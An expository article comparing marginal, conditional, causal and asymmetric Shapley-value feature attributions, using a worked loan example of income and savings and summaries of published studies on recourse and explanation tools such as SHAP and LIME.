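# Causal and conventional feature attribution, for recourse and for explaining model behaviour

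## Attribution, causal models and recourse: the background

Feature attribution explains a predictive model's output by giving each input feature a number for its share of a single prediction, such as one loan applicant's credit score. Conventional methods treat the inputs as variables that can be changed independently. Causal methods also use knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, for instance that higher income tends to increase savings. The two kinds of method can give different numbers for the same person and model.

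Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because a model scored the application too low. The applicant might ask which inputs the scoring function uses, which of their circumstances led to the score, and what they should change to get the loan. People can express all three questions as "why was I refused?", but the answers may have little in common. If the function uses only savings, then savings are the whole answer to the first question. Income may still be part of the answer to the second, because a low income may be why the savings are low. The answer to the third depends on what the applicant can change and what else would change as a result.

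*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) starts with a 28-year-old software engineer whose bank rejects her mortgage application, and who wants to know why and what to do next. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) treats feature importance as a family of questions and shows by counterexample that a feature can matter in one sense and be irrelevant in another. In one case, X causes M and M causes Y. X adds nothing to a prediction of Y once M is known, but changing X still changes Y.

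### Dividing a prediction among its features

The prediction function f turns a list of feature values x = (x1, ..., xn) into a score. Attribution treats f as fixed once the bank has trained it, whether or not it predicts well. A local attribution explains f(x) for one person, which is what a refused applicant needs. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole population, and is often built by averaging local ones. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages local attributions of the probability that a classifier gives to each person's true class, so a feature's average can be read as its share of the model's accuracy.

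A share has to be a share of something. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once one has said what the input should have been instead. The usual reference point, or baseline, is the average prediction over the data, f0 = E[f(X)]. (Capital X stands for the features of a randomly drawn person, small x for those of the person in question.) The attributions φ1 to φn then fill the gap between the baseline and the actual score:

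f(x) = f0 + φ1 + φ2 + ... + φn

Read this way, a set of attributions explains why an applicant received this score rather than the average one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give this reading in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, but caution that there may be no possible applicant whose score equals the average, so the contrast may be with an outcome that nobody expected. A refused applicant would more naturally compare the score with the approval threshold, which usually differs from the average.

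Most of the methods in dispute divide the gap with a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. One begins with no feature known, reveals the features one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The bookkeeping needs a value function v(S), a rule that gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. In any one order of revealing, feature i contributes the value just after its turn minus the value just before it. That contribution depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all n! orders:

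φi = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(features before i, together with i) − v(features before i)]

With two features there are only two orders, and the first feature receives

φ1 = ½ [v({1}) − v({})] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Ten features can be added in 3,628,800 different orders, but these produce only 1,024 distinct sets. Because each additional feature doubles the number of sets, software usually samples them or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

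The appeal of the rule is that no other satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) − f0, with nothing left over.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Nullity: a feature that never changes v, whatever else is already known, receives zero.
- Symmetry: two features that change v by equal amounts in every situation receive equal attributions.

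Any weighted average of orders satisfies efficiency, because the steps within each order add up to the difference between v({}) and v of the full set. The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues therefore keep efficiency, though they give up symmetry by averaging only over chosen orders, usually those that put causes before their effects.

Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls linearity mathematically convenient but "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. They illustrate the problem with a model that multiplies its inputs. If the features are independent and average zero, the expected product is zero until the last feature is known, so every feature receives an equal share of the score. With two such features at 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each gets 0.5. Causal and conventional value functions give the same result here because the features are unrelated.

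The converse of nullity does not hold. As Raskutti and colleagues note, a feature that matters can still get an attribution of zero if it pushes the prediction up in some orders and down in others, and these effects cancel. More importantly, the four conditions constrain v, not f, as Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, and Janzing and colleagues both stress. A feature that f ignores may still change v(S) if its value gives information about a feature that f does use. The central disagreement between the methods is whether such a feature deserves credit, and the answer depends on the choice of v, not on the Shapley formula.

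### Causal models and the do-operator

One of the candidates for v requires a model of how the features produce one another. The standard tool is a structural causal model: a graph, with a set of equations that say how each variable arises from its direct causes and from noise. For income X1 and savings X2, such a model might read

X1 := noise1

X2 := 0.5·X1 + noise2

As Beretta (2026) explains in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, the sign := marks an assignment from right to left, so income helps determine savings, not the reverse. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out, such as rent, family and spending habits. In the matching graph, an arrow runs from income to savings. A variable's parents are its direct causes. Its ancestors are all the variables that lead to it through a chain of arrows, and its descendants are all those it leads to in the same way.

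Two variables can also move together because a third causes both. This common cause, called a confounder, is often unmeasured. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) give the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, which might be correlated because of a shared genetic predisposition. If that were the only reason for the correlation, treating either condition would not improve the other.

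The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. Observing that savings X2 equal x gives evidence about other variables, since people with small savings tend to have small incomes. Setting X2 to x from outside, written do(X2 = x), replaces the equation for savings with a constant. In the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into savings and leaves the other equations unchanged. Emptying someone's bank account does not cut their salary, so expected income stays at its average under do(X2 = x), whereas it varies with x when savings are only observed. Observing income and setting it have the same consequences for savings in this small model, because nothing causes income except its own noise. They would differ if a confounder, such as family wealth, affected both income and savings.

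Observational data alone cannot show which of two variables causes the other, however much of it there is. Beretta notes that for any joint distribution of two variables, a model in which the first causes the second and a model in which the second causes the first can both fit perfectly. Determining the direction requires an experiment or an assumption.

Unlike a graph alone, the equations also support claims about individuals. Given a person's actual values, one can work out that person's noise terms, hold them fixed, change one variable and recompute the rest. The result is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened to that person, and it can differ sharply from the average. In an example of Beretta's, a drug benefits 90 per cent of patients and harms the other 10 per cent, so giving it to everyone is right on average but wrong for a patient in the smaller group. A loan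 applicant who asks what to do faces the same problem, because the effect of a pay rise on their savings may differ from the average effect.

### Three value functions and their names

A scoring function needs all its inputs, but v(S) is defined as its prediction when some are unknown, so something has to replace the missing ones. For example, an applicant's income may be known but not their savings.

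The marginal value function, E[f(x_S, X_rest)], fills in the unknown features from the data regardless of the values of the known ones. In practice, one replaces each person's income in the data set with the applicant's, leaves their savings unchanged, runs the model on these composite people and averages the scores.

The conditional value function, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages only over people with the applicant's income, whose savings will be typical of that income. Few people may match the applicant on several features at once, so in practice estimating it requires a further statistical model of how the features vary together.

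The causal value function, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], asks what savings would follow if someone set the income to that value.

When the features are independent and do not affect one another, the marginal, conditional and causal versions agree. They differ when income causes savings and nothing confounds the two. If income is known, the causal and conditional versions shift the expected savings in the same way, and the marginal version does not shift it. If savings are known, only the conditional version shifts the expected income.

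| Term used here | What stands in for the unknown features | Other names | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | Values drawn from all the data | "Interventional", off-manifold | None about the features |
| Conditional Shapley values | Values from cases that match the known features | Observational, on-manifold | None |
| Causal Shapley values | Values that would follow from setting the known features | do-Shapley values | A causal model of the features |

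The word "interventional" can be misleading. In the widely used software package SHAP, the tool for tree-based models has an option of that name that requires a background data set, takes no causal graph, and computes the marginal version. Since version 0.47 the default setting has been "auto", which selects this option whenever the user supplies background data. Many people who have run "interventional SHAP" have therefore made no assumption about how income affects savings.

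The name "interventional" has a sound basis in the distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between a person's real features and the values entered into the program. Inside the program, only the inputs cause the output, and changing one input leaves the others unchanged, so applying the do-operator to the inputs gives exactly the marginal expectation. This is a real intervention, but only on the program's inputs. Heskes and colleagues wanted interventions on the features in the world, and they chose the name "causal" because "interventional" was already in use.

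Older work adds to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined its values with the conditional expectation, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, estimated them by drawing the unknown features from the marginal distribution. Kumar and colleagues list what several methods define and what they compute, and the two differ for KernelSHAP.

Attribution methods can also differ in what they explain. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) apply the causal value function to an outcome Y of the causal model instead of a prediction f(X). The formula looks almost the same, but if Y is whether the applicant would repay, the resulting attributions describe the causes of repayment rather than the bank's model.

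### Recourse

Recourse is an action that a person refused by a model can take to obtain a favourable decision. Published definitions differ in emphasis. Karimi and colleagues collect one that describes recourse as "the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". The word "fixed" makes explicit that the model stays the same, so any change has to come from the applicant.

Karimi and colleagues distinguish contrastive explanations from consequential recommendations. A contrastive explanation describes a profile that would have received the loan, such as the same applicant with higher savings. Finding one requires only the function f, because its inputs can be varied freely. A consequential recommendation gives actions that would lead the applicant to such a profile. It also requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, because one action can affect several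 features. A new job, for example, changes income and, over time, savings. Advice that treats each feature as separately adjustable may be needlessly demanding or impossible to follow. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than fifty technical papers, most of which treat the search for the smallest sufficient change as an optimisation problem. The great majority produced contrastive explanations rather than recommendations.

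Neither has to involve an attribution. It is an open question how much an attribution, which lists each feature's share of a prediction, helps with forming a plan of action. Recourse also doesn't guarantee improvement, meaning a change in the real outcome that the model predicts. For example, a loan applicant who borrows from a relative to raise their bank balance for a month may be approved without becoming more likely to repay.

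### A running example

One small case will serve for comparing the methods. It has two features, income X1 and savings X2, each measured from its average in the population, so that 0 means average and negative numbers mean below average. Income causes savings:

X2 = 0.5·X1 + noise

The noise averages zero and is independent of income. The bank's model receives both features but computes

f = 2·X2

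and so ignores income. Approval requires a score of at least 0. The applicant has X1 = −2 and X2 = −3, which gives a score of −6 and a refusal.

People with this income have savings of −1 on average. The applicant's savings are 2 lower than that, so the noise term is −2. Part of the shortfall goes with the low income, and a larger part has other sources. Heskes and colleagues use an example of the same form, with letters in place of the numbers, to compare their method with its rivals. The example is deliberately extreme. Real models seldom ignore a feature completely, and real thresholds seldom equal the average score. Here the threshold does equal the average, so the gap between the applicant and the baseline is also the gap between the applicant and approval.

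Every version of the value function gives v({}) = 0, the average score, when neither feature is known. Every version gives −6 when both features are known, and also when only savings are known, because the model uses only savings. The versions can differ only in v({1}), the expected score for someone when all we know is that their income is low.

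## The case for describing the function alone

In the running example, the marginal version sets the disputed value, v({1}), to 0, the population average. Its defenders think this is right because the bank's program returns the same score whatever income a clerk types in. In their view, an explanation of an algorithm should report how its output responds to its inputs, not how people come to have those inputs.

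*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) developed this idea before SHAP, for regulators and for people who want to know why a program decided against them. Its main example is a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, among other inputs. Men can lift more on average, so gender and lifting ability both correlate with hiring, and the correlations alone cannot show which input the software uses. The answer may matter in court, because an employer might be able to defend selection by lifting ability as a business necessity.

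Datta and colleagues propose measuring an input's influence by experimenting on the software. In their illustration, the software approves 20 per cent of the women who apply. An analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, and the number of approvals stays the same. Doing the same to lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20 per cent. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the outcome for women more than gender does, no matter how closely the two are correlated. An input's influence is the difference between a quantity of interest on the real data and the same quantity after that input is replaced with random values.

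Changing one input at a time can miss the influence that inputs have in combination. If a program approves only people who are both old and well paid, changing either entry alone leaves a young, low-paid applicant refused, so neither input seems to have any influence. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data and checked its results for 19,537 people. For more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the outcome. They therefore replaced inputs in sets, drawing each set's replacement values jointly to preserve the correlations within it, and used the Shapley rule to average what each input added. For one person's score, this procedure gives the marginal Shapley values.

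They also trained four kinds of classifier on the census data and on survey data about arrests, once with gender as an input and once without. For logistic regression on the census data, removing gender lowered their influence measure from 0.036 to 0, but lowered the correlation between gender and the output only from 0.218 to 0.215. The zero follows from the measure's definition, so the small change in correlation is more informative. It shows that an auditor who looked only at correlations could hardly have told the two classifiers apart. The correlation is still real, because other inputs carry information about gender.

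### Facts about a person and entries in a program

Janzing and colleagues used this reasoning to argue for a particular value function in Shapley explanations. Their argument depends on distinguishing the facts about a person from the program's inputs, which ordinarily copy those facts. The facts may cause one another, share hidden causes, or be effects of what the model predicts. These relationships don't change how the program computes its output, Y = f(X1, ..., Xn), which depends only on the inputs.

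Suppose someone now fixes the entries in a set S at the values x_S:

1. Fixing an entry cuts its link to the fact that it normally copies. The fact itself stays as it was, and so does everything that the fact causes. Typing a different income into a form doesn't change anyone's savings.
2. The remaining entries go on copying the facts of whichever person comes along. They keep their usual joint distribution, including all the correlations among them.
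3. The expected output is therefore the average of f over those usual values, with x_S in the fixed places.

In symbols, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The only causal knowledge the derivation needs is that the input entries cause the output, which is true of any program. Conditioning on X_S = x_S instead would attribute some of the other entries' influence on the output to S.

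Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function f(x1, x2) = x1, which does not use x2. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1.

| Known features | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | x1 | 1/2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

Under the conditional version the second feature receives

φ2 = ½ (x1 − ½) + ½ (x1 − x1) = x1/2 − ¼

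For a person with x1 = 1, the score is ½ above average and each feature gets ¼. The marginal version gives the whole ½ to x1 and nothing to x2. If x2 were the cause of x1, and a method revealed causes first, the unused x2 would get the whole ½. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already noticed that conditional values can credit unused features. They proposed the Dummy axiom, which requires a value of zero for any input that never changes f. Dummy applies to the function itself, while nullity applies to v.

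The running example comes out the same way. The marginal version averages the score over everyone's savings, so v({1}) = 2·E[X2] = 0, and the attributions are

income: ½ [0 − 0] + ½ [−6 − (−6)] = 0

savings: ½ [−6 − 0] + ½ [−6 − 0] = −6

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that for linear models, each marginal value equals the feature's coefficient times its deviation from the mean. Here that is 0 × (−2) = 0 for income and 2 × (−3) = −6 for savings. The conditional version would set v({1}) at −2, the expected score of people with this income, and attribute −1 to income and −5 to savings.

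To someone who wants a description of the program, that −1 is an error. A low income may well have held down the applicant's savings, but that is a fact about the applicant's life, and the bank's software would be the same if it were false.

### Tests on models with known answers

Janzing and colleagues backed their argument with numerical tests. They used linear functions because they reasoned that the correct attribution would be obvious. For a linear function, f(x) minus its average is a sum of one term per feature, each a coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. They computed marginal values with KernelSHAP and conditional values with shapr, a package that implements the estimators of Aas, Jullum and Løland, and compared both with those terms.

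In the first tests, the researchers drew features from correlated Gaussian distributions, with new coefficients, new correlations and a new case to explain in each of 1,000 runs. One coefficient was zero in the tests with three features, and three were zero in the tests with ten. A further test used the Human Activity Recognition data, which has 10,299 cases of smartphone measurements with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted the fourth from the other three. They needed only a function whose coefficients they could see, so it didn't matter to them whether the model predicted well.

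They present the errors as histograms, without summary statistics, and conclude that the marginal version is the better choice. The marginal version's most precise results in the Gaussian tests came mainly from features with zero coefficients, for which any nonzero attribution counted as an error.

These results carry little weight in the dispute, because the standard of accuracy already assumes the view being tested. For a linear function, coefficient times deviation equals the marginal Shapley value. The marginal version can therefore differ from it only through sampling error, whereas the conditional version estimates a different quantity whenever features are correlated. Someone who thinks that income deserves part of the −6 would reject the standard along with the attribution. The tests do show that the two versions diverge on real data as well as in constructed examples, but the case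 for preferring one of them still rests on the argument about facts and entries.

Sundararajan and Najmi raised a difficulty about the deviation from the mean. Let f = X1 + X2, where each feature is either 1 or 2, and consider a person with 2 for both. If 2 is common for the first feature and rare for the second, the second gets the larger share, although both enter the function in the same way. They call this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because the unusual value does more to explain why the score is above average. Their answer is persuasive as long as the question is why this score differs from the average. The example also shows that marginal values depend on the population, which supplies the baseline and the replacement values, as well as on the function, so "describing the function alone" is a slight overstatement.

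### When the function is not the subject

Chen and colleagues accept the argument when the goal is to explain a particular model, but not for every use of attribution. They describe marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. In one demonstration, they fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but leaving out body mass index. Body mass index received zero credit under the marginal method, while the conditional method gave it some credit and reduced the credit of the features in the model. They suggest that crediting omitted features could help detect bias, since a model may still depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates after developers remove the feature itself.

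Chen and colleagues also took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. A biologist looking for genes to test wants the ones that affect the response, whether or not the lasso kept them. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, the model itself shared weight among correlated features. So a researcher who wants correlated features to share credit can sometimes change the model and keep using marginal values.

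Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) make a more general argument for the conditional version in *Explaining by Removing*. They argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. This consistency matters if v(S) is meant as a prediction by someone who has learned only x_S. Janzing and colleagues mean it as the result of an experiment on a program, and such an experiment need not preserve the correlations among the inputs.

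Practice has moved towards the marginal version, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes as dominant in recent work and in the most widely used software. But Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice between the marginal and conditional versions "not a settled matter" and treats them as estimates of different quantities. Gnasso favours the conditional version for asking which features carry information about a prediction, and grants that the marginal version answers a question about intervening on the function.

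### What common tools do with an absent feature

Covert and colleagues compare 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which output they examine, and how they summarise the effect. Much of the disagreement between popular tools comes from how they remove features.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple additive model to the outputs of f on altered copies of the case. For images, it replaces the missing parts with a default such as grey pixels. For tabular data, it draws replacements at random, excluding the person's own value or the range that contains it. Covert and colleagues object that this exclusion does not fully remove the feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value.

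Integrated gradients, a method for differentiable models such as neural networks, moves all the features together in a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the actual case x, without removing any. Each feature's attribution is its total change multiplied by the average slope of f in that feature's direction along that line. In the running example, the slope for savings is always 2, so with average income and savings as the baseline, savings get −3 × 2 = −6 and income gets 0. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a baseline of all zeros can give odd results, because what zero means for a feature may be arbitrary.

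TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for models made of decision trees, has two modes. In the older, path-dependent mode, it follows both branches wherever a tree splits on a missing feature, and weights each branch by the share of the data that went down it.

| Method | What stands in for an absent feature | Nearest value function |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, images | A default value | f at a single reference case |
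| LIME, tables | Random values other than the person's own | None exactly |
| Integrated gradients | Nothing; features move together from a baseline | f at a single reference case |
| KernelSHAP | Values from all the data | Marginal |
| TreeSHAP, "interventional" | Values from a background data set | Marginal |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Both branches, weighted by the data | Conditional, roughly |

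Despite these differences, every method in the table would give income an attribution of zero in the running example. Even path-dependent TreeSHAP would do so if the bank's model were a set of trees that split only on savings because, as Kumar and colleagues note, such trees contain no information about how income is distributed. Only methods that separately estimate how the features vary together, such as those in shapr, give income any credit. The tools can disagree much more about features that the model does use.

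### Impossible inputs

The marginal version runs the model on composite people, some of whom could not exist. Kumar and colleagues consider a data set in which X1 and X2 are independent and X3 is their product. To compute v({1,2}) for a person with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the marginal version draws x3 from the rest of the data. It may draw −1, although x3 can only be 6. The training data contained nothing like this, so the model's output depends on how the fitted function extends beyond the data.

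To extend their example, suppose one model returns x3 and another returns x1 times x2. The two agree on every real case. For the person at (2, 3, 6), both return 6, compared with an average output of 0. The marginal version attributes all 6 to x3 in the first model, and 3 each to x1 and x2 in the second. The conditional version gives both models the same attributions, because it averages only over cases that can occur.

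Someone auditing the software may want the distinction that the marginal version draws, because a typing error in x3 would change the first model's output but not the second's. Datta and colleagues list detecting faulty input data among the purposes of transparency. But a person who asks why they scored 6 can reasonably object to an answer that depends on the model's output for people who could not exist.

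Impossible inputs cannot distort the marginal values of a linear function, because its slopes are the same everywhere, but they can distort those of flexible models such as neural networks. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, regard the resulting errors as a flaw in any importance measure that shuffles features without restriction, and propose conditional and restricted alternatives. A developer can also build a discriminatory model that looks fair under explanation methods of this kind.

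Avoiding impossible inputs creates other problems. Errors in the estimated conditional distributions become errors in the attributions, and Sundararajan and Najmi found conditional values highly sensitive to sparse data. The results also depend on which features the explanation includes. Suppose a model adds two independent features, A and B, and someone includes a third feature, C, that always equals B but that the model ignores. The conditional version halves B's attribution and gives the other half to C, even though the model's scores have not changed. The marginal version leaves the attributions of A and B unchanged. Kumar and colleagues, who discuss duplicated features of this kind, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

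*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise that computes the interventional quantity but fills in missing features only with realistic values. This is of limited help in the product example. Once x1 and x2 are fixed, the only realistic x3 is 6, so x1 and x2 would again receive credit in the model that uses only x3. When features determine one another exactly, an explainer must either use impossible inputs or credit unused features.

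### Irrelevant features with large attributions

Huang and Marques-Silva reject Shapley explanations altogether. They start from minimal sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if its values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

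*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no features, where the model returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. For the case (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and x1 and x2 alone guarantee it. x3 is therefore irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8, because the calculation averages over the orders in which features can be revealed, and some orders reveal x3 before x1. While x1 is unknown, the model might still use x3, so learning that x3 = 1 raises the expected output. For the case (1, 1, 1), x1 belongs to a minimal sufficient set but has a Shapley value of zero, because its effects in different orders cancel.

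An irrelevant feature can even receive the Shapley value of largest magnitude. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva use a function of four features that returns 1 only when x4 = 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. For the case (1, 1, 1, 1), it returns 0, and changing x4 would not alter that. But x4 has a Shapley value of 0.17, while each of the relevant features has −0.12. They prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

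The proofs show that these cases exist but not how often they arise in trained models, and Huang and Marques-Silva describe their lower bounds on the number of such functions as fairly loose. The examples also don't contradict the guarantee that Janzing and colleagues wanted, because the marginal version is guaranteed to give zero only to a feature that the function never uses, and all of these functions use the feature in question for some inputs. The value of 0.17 is correct as an average of how much learning x4 changes the expected output. It would mislead a person who took the largest number to be the reason for their own result, or who expected a change in x4 to reverse that result.

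Changing the value function would not remove the irrelevant feature's credit. Huang and Marques-Silva treat all combinations of inputs as equally likely, which makes the features independent, so all three versions agree as long as the features do not affect one another. The credit comes from averaging over orders, which all three versions do.

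## The case for ordering features by cause: asymmetric Shapley values

The ordinary Shapley formula gives the same weight to orders that reveal savings before income as to orders that reveal income first. Frye and colleagues see no need for equal weights when we know that income affects savings. They keep the conditional value function and change only the weights on the orders. Unlike the marginal version that Janzing and colleagues defend, the resulting asymmetric Shapley values (ASVs) reflect both the program and the process that produced the data.

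### The argument against symmetry

Under the conditional value function, the symmetry axiom applies when two features carry identical information about the model's output, whatever other features are known. Frye and colleagues point out that this usually means each feature determines the other. Suppose an employer's pay scale gives every grade its own salary, and a bank's model takes both grade and salary as inputs. Learning either reveals the other, so the axiom splits the credit equally between them, even though the grade sets the salary. This rules out giving all the credit to the grade, which an analyst might prefer because it is the cause.

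Frye and colleagues argue only that analysts should be free to favour causes, not that causes always deserve the credit. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to symmetry when paying people for training data. If one contributor copies another's data, under symmetry the copier is entitled to an equal share of the payment.

Ordering can also remove attributions that look absurd. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose, but one breakfast does not affect whether the patient has diabetes. A good model still uses breakfast, because a large one can explain a high reading without diabetes. Equally weighted conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, which a reader could mistake for protection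 against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a different remedy, but putting causes first also works here. Breakfast alone gives no information about diabetes, so it receives zero if it is revealed before glucose, and the glucose reading receives the rest. However, the zero hides the model's use of breakfast.

### Weighting the orders

The asymmetric formula replaces the factor 1/n! with a weight w for each order:

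φi = the sum, over all orders, of w(order) × [v(features before i, together with i) − v(features before i)]

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Of the four axioms, only symmetry depends on equal weights. Nullity still holds with unequal weights because a feature that never changes v contributes zero in every order, so its weighted average is also zero.

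Frye and colleagues describe ASVs as the unique attributions that satisfy the three remaining axioms. Lee and colleagues state the underlying theorem, which Weber published in 1988, with one more condition, monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that no feature receive a negative attribution if learning more features never lowers v. This condition is necessary because, with two features, weights of 2 and −1 on the two orders also give attributions that satisfy efficiency, linearity and nullity. Even with monotonicity, the axioms allow a family of attributions, one for each choice of weights, and give no reason to prefer any of them. The case for putting causes first therefore has to rest on something else.

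Frye and colleagues suggest two causal choices:

- The distal weighting gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero to all others. A cause's attribution then shows how far it moves the expected prediction while its effects are still unknown. An effect is credited only with what it adds once its causes are known.
- The proximate weighting puts effects before their causes, so a cause earns credit only for what its effects have not already revealed. Frye and colleagues use a variant of it to test college admissions models for discrimination.

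The distal rule weights all permitted orders equally, as Faigle and Kern proposed in 1992 for games in which some players have to join before others.

### Why a partial order is enough

Few people who build a model with hundreds of features could draw a complete causal graph of them. The distal weighting needs only the pairs in which the analyst knows which feature is the cause. If the analyst knows no such pairs, it reduces to the ordinary Shapley value. If the analyst knows only that one feature is a cause of all the others, that feature goes first and the others follow in every possible order. If the analyst knows the complete causal sequence, only one order remains and there is no averaging.

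A recent medical application shows how this works. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, explain predictions of relapse-free survival in colorectal cancer. They assume that gene activity (G) affects the stage of the disease (D), but not that either comes before or after characteristics such as age (C). With one feature of each kind, three orders remain: GDC, GCD and CGD. Stage follows genes alone in one of them and both other features in two, so

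φD = 1/3 × [v({G,D}) − v({G})] + 2/3 × [v({G,C,D}) − v({G,C})]

Their data covered 845 patients. They measured performance by the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly (guessing gives 0.5). Their best model scored 0.754, and a model without the genes scored only 0.023 lower, at 0.731. Conditional Shapley values that weight all orderings equally attributed 0.130 of the C-index to the genes and 0.091 to disease stage. Putting genes before stage changed these figures to 0.173 and 0.062. Most of the genes' apparent importance thus came from the switch to conditional Shapley values, and the ordering added a further 0.043. That addition depends on an assumption about biology that van de Wiel and colleagues did not test with the survival data, and they warn against reading the values causally without further assumptions.

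*shapr* (2025) describes a package of the same name that computes ASVs in R and Python. The user supplies a partial causal order, placing features with no known order in the same group.

Even after some orders are excluded, there may be far too many to go through one by one. But a feature's contribution depends only on which features come before it, not on their sequence, so software can treat many orders as one. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, tried this on the benchmark causal network Child and reduced its 741 billion permitted orders to an average of about 2,003 distinct cases per feature. Where that is still too many, one can sample orders. On the same network, 1,000 sampled orders gave an average relative error of about 8 per cent.

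Companeetz and colleagues also prove that a causal order can make an exact calculation feasible. In their example, one cause influences all the other features, which are otherwise unrelated. Ordinary conditional Shapley values are then intractable even for a model that uses a single feature. If the common cause always comes first, the other features become independent for the rest of the calculation, which makes it much easier for models such as decision trees.

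### Income first in the running example

For the refused applicant, the conditional value function gives v({}) = 0, v({1}) = −2 and v({2}) = v({1,2}) = −6. Each order then gives its own pair of attributions:

- With income first, income receives −2 − 0 = −2 and savings receive −6 − (−2) = −4.
- With savings first, savings receive −6 − 0 = −6 and income receives −6 − (−6) = 0.

| Weighting of the orders | Income | Savings |
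|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1 | −5 |
| Distal (income first) | −2 | −4 |
| Proximate (savings first) | 0 | −6 |

Of the shortfall in savings, 1 goes with the low income and 2 has other sources. The bank's function doubles the shortfall, so the distal figures are 2 in size for income and 4 for savings. The proximate figures match the marginal Shapley values because income adds no information about the score once savings are known.

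In this example, the marginal version gives the same figures whichever feature comes first. Ordering matters only because learning someone's income changes what one expects their savings to be. Frye and colleagues therefore insist on the conditional value function, arguing that one has to get the correlations right before adding causal knowledge.

### Experiments on census data and brain signals

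Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 84.7 per cent of the test cases, compared with 76 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. They then placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, marital status and occupation, and weighted every order within each group equally. This partial order is easy to defend, since education cannot change someone's age. It leaves 4! × 8! = 967,680 orders, or one in 495 of the 12! possible orders.

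They computed global attributions in three ways. The marginal version gave marital status much more credit than "relationship", a feature that records, for example, whether someone is a husband. The conditional version gave the two equal credit, because they are so closely correlated. Both gave sex a fairly small share. The third version, which put the four background features first, gave sex the largest share of all twelve features, about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

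Accuracy here means the average probability given to the correct answer. Because the answers split 76/24, it starts at roughly 64 per cent when no feature is known, so no single feature could account for most of the final figure. Frye and colleagues conclude that sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours well enough to be a strong predictor of income by itself. This finding is about the information in the data as the network uses it, and does not show how much the network's output would change if someone changed only the entry for sex.

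In the second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to recognise epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Each recording was divided into 178 time steps. Most seizures last between 30 and 120 seconds, so a recording is normally either entirely within a seizure or entirely outside one. To compute asymmetric Shapley values, they revealed the time steps strictly from first to last. These values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second.

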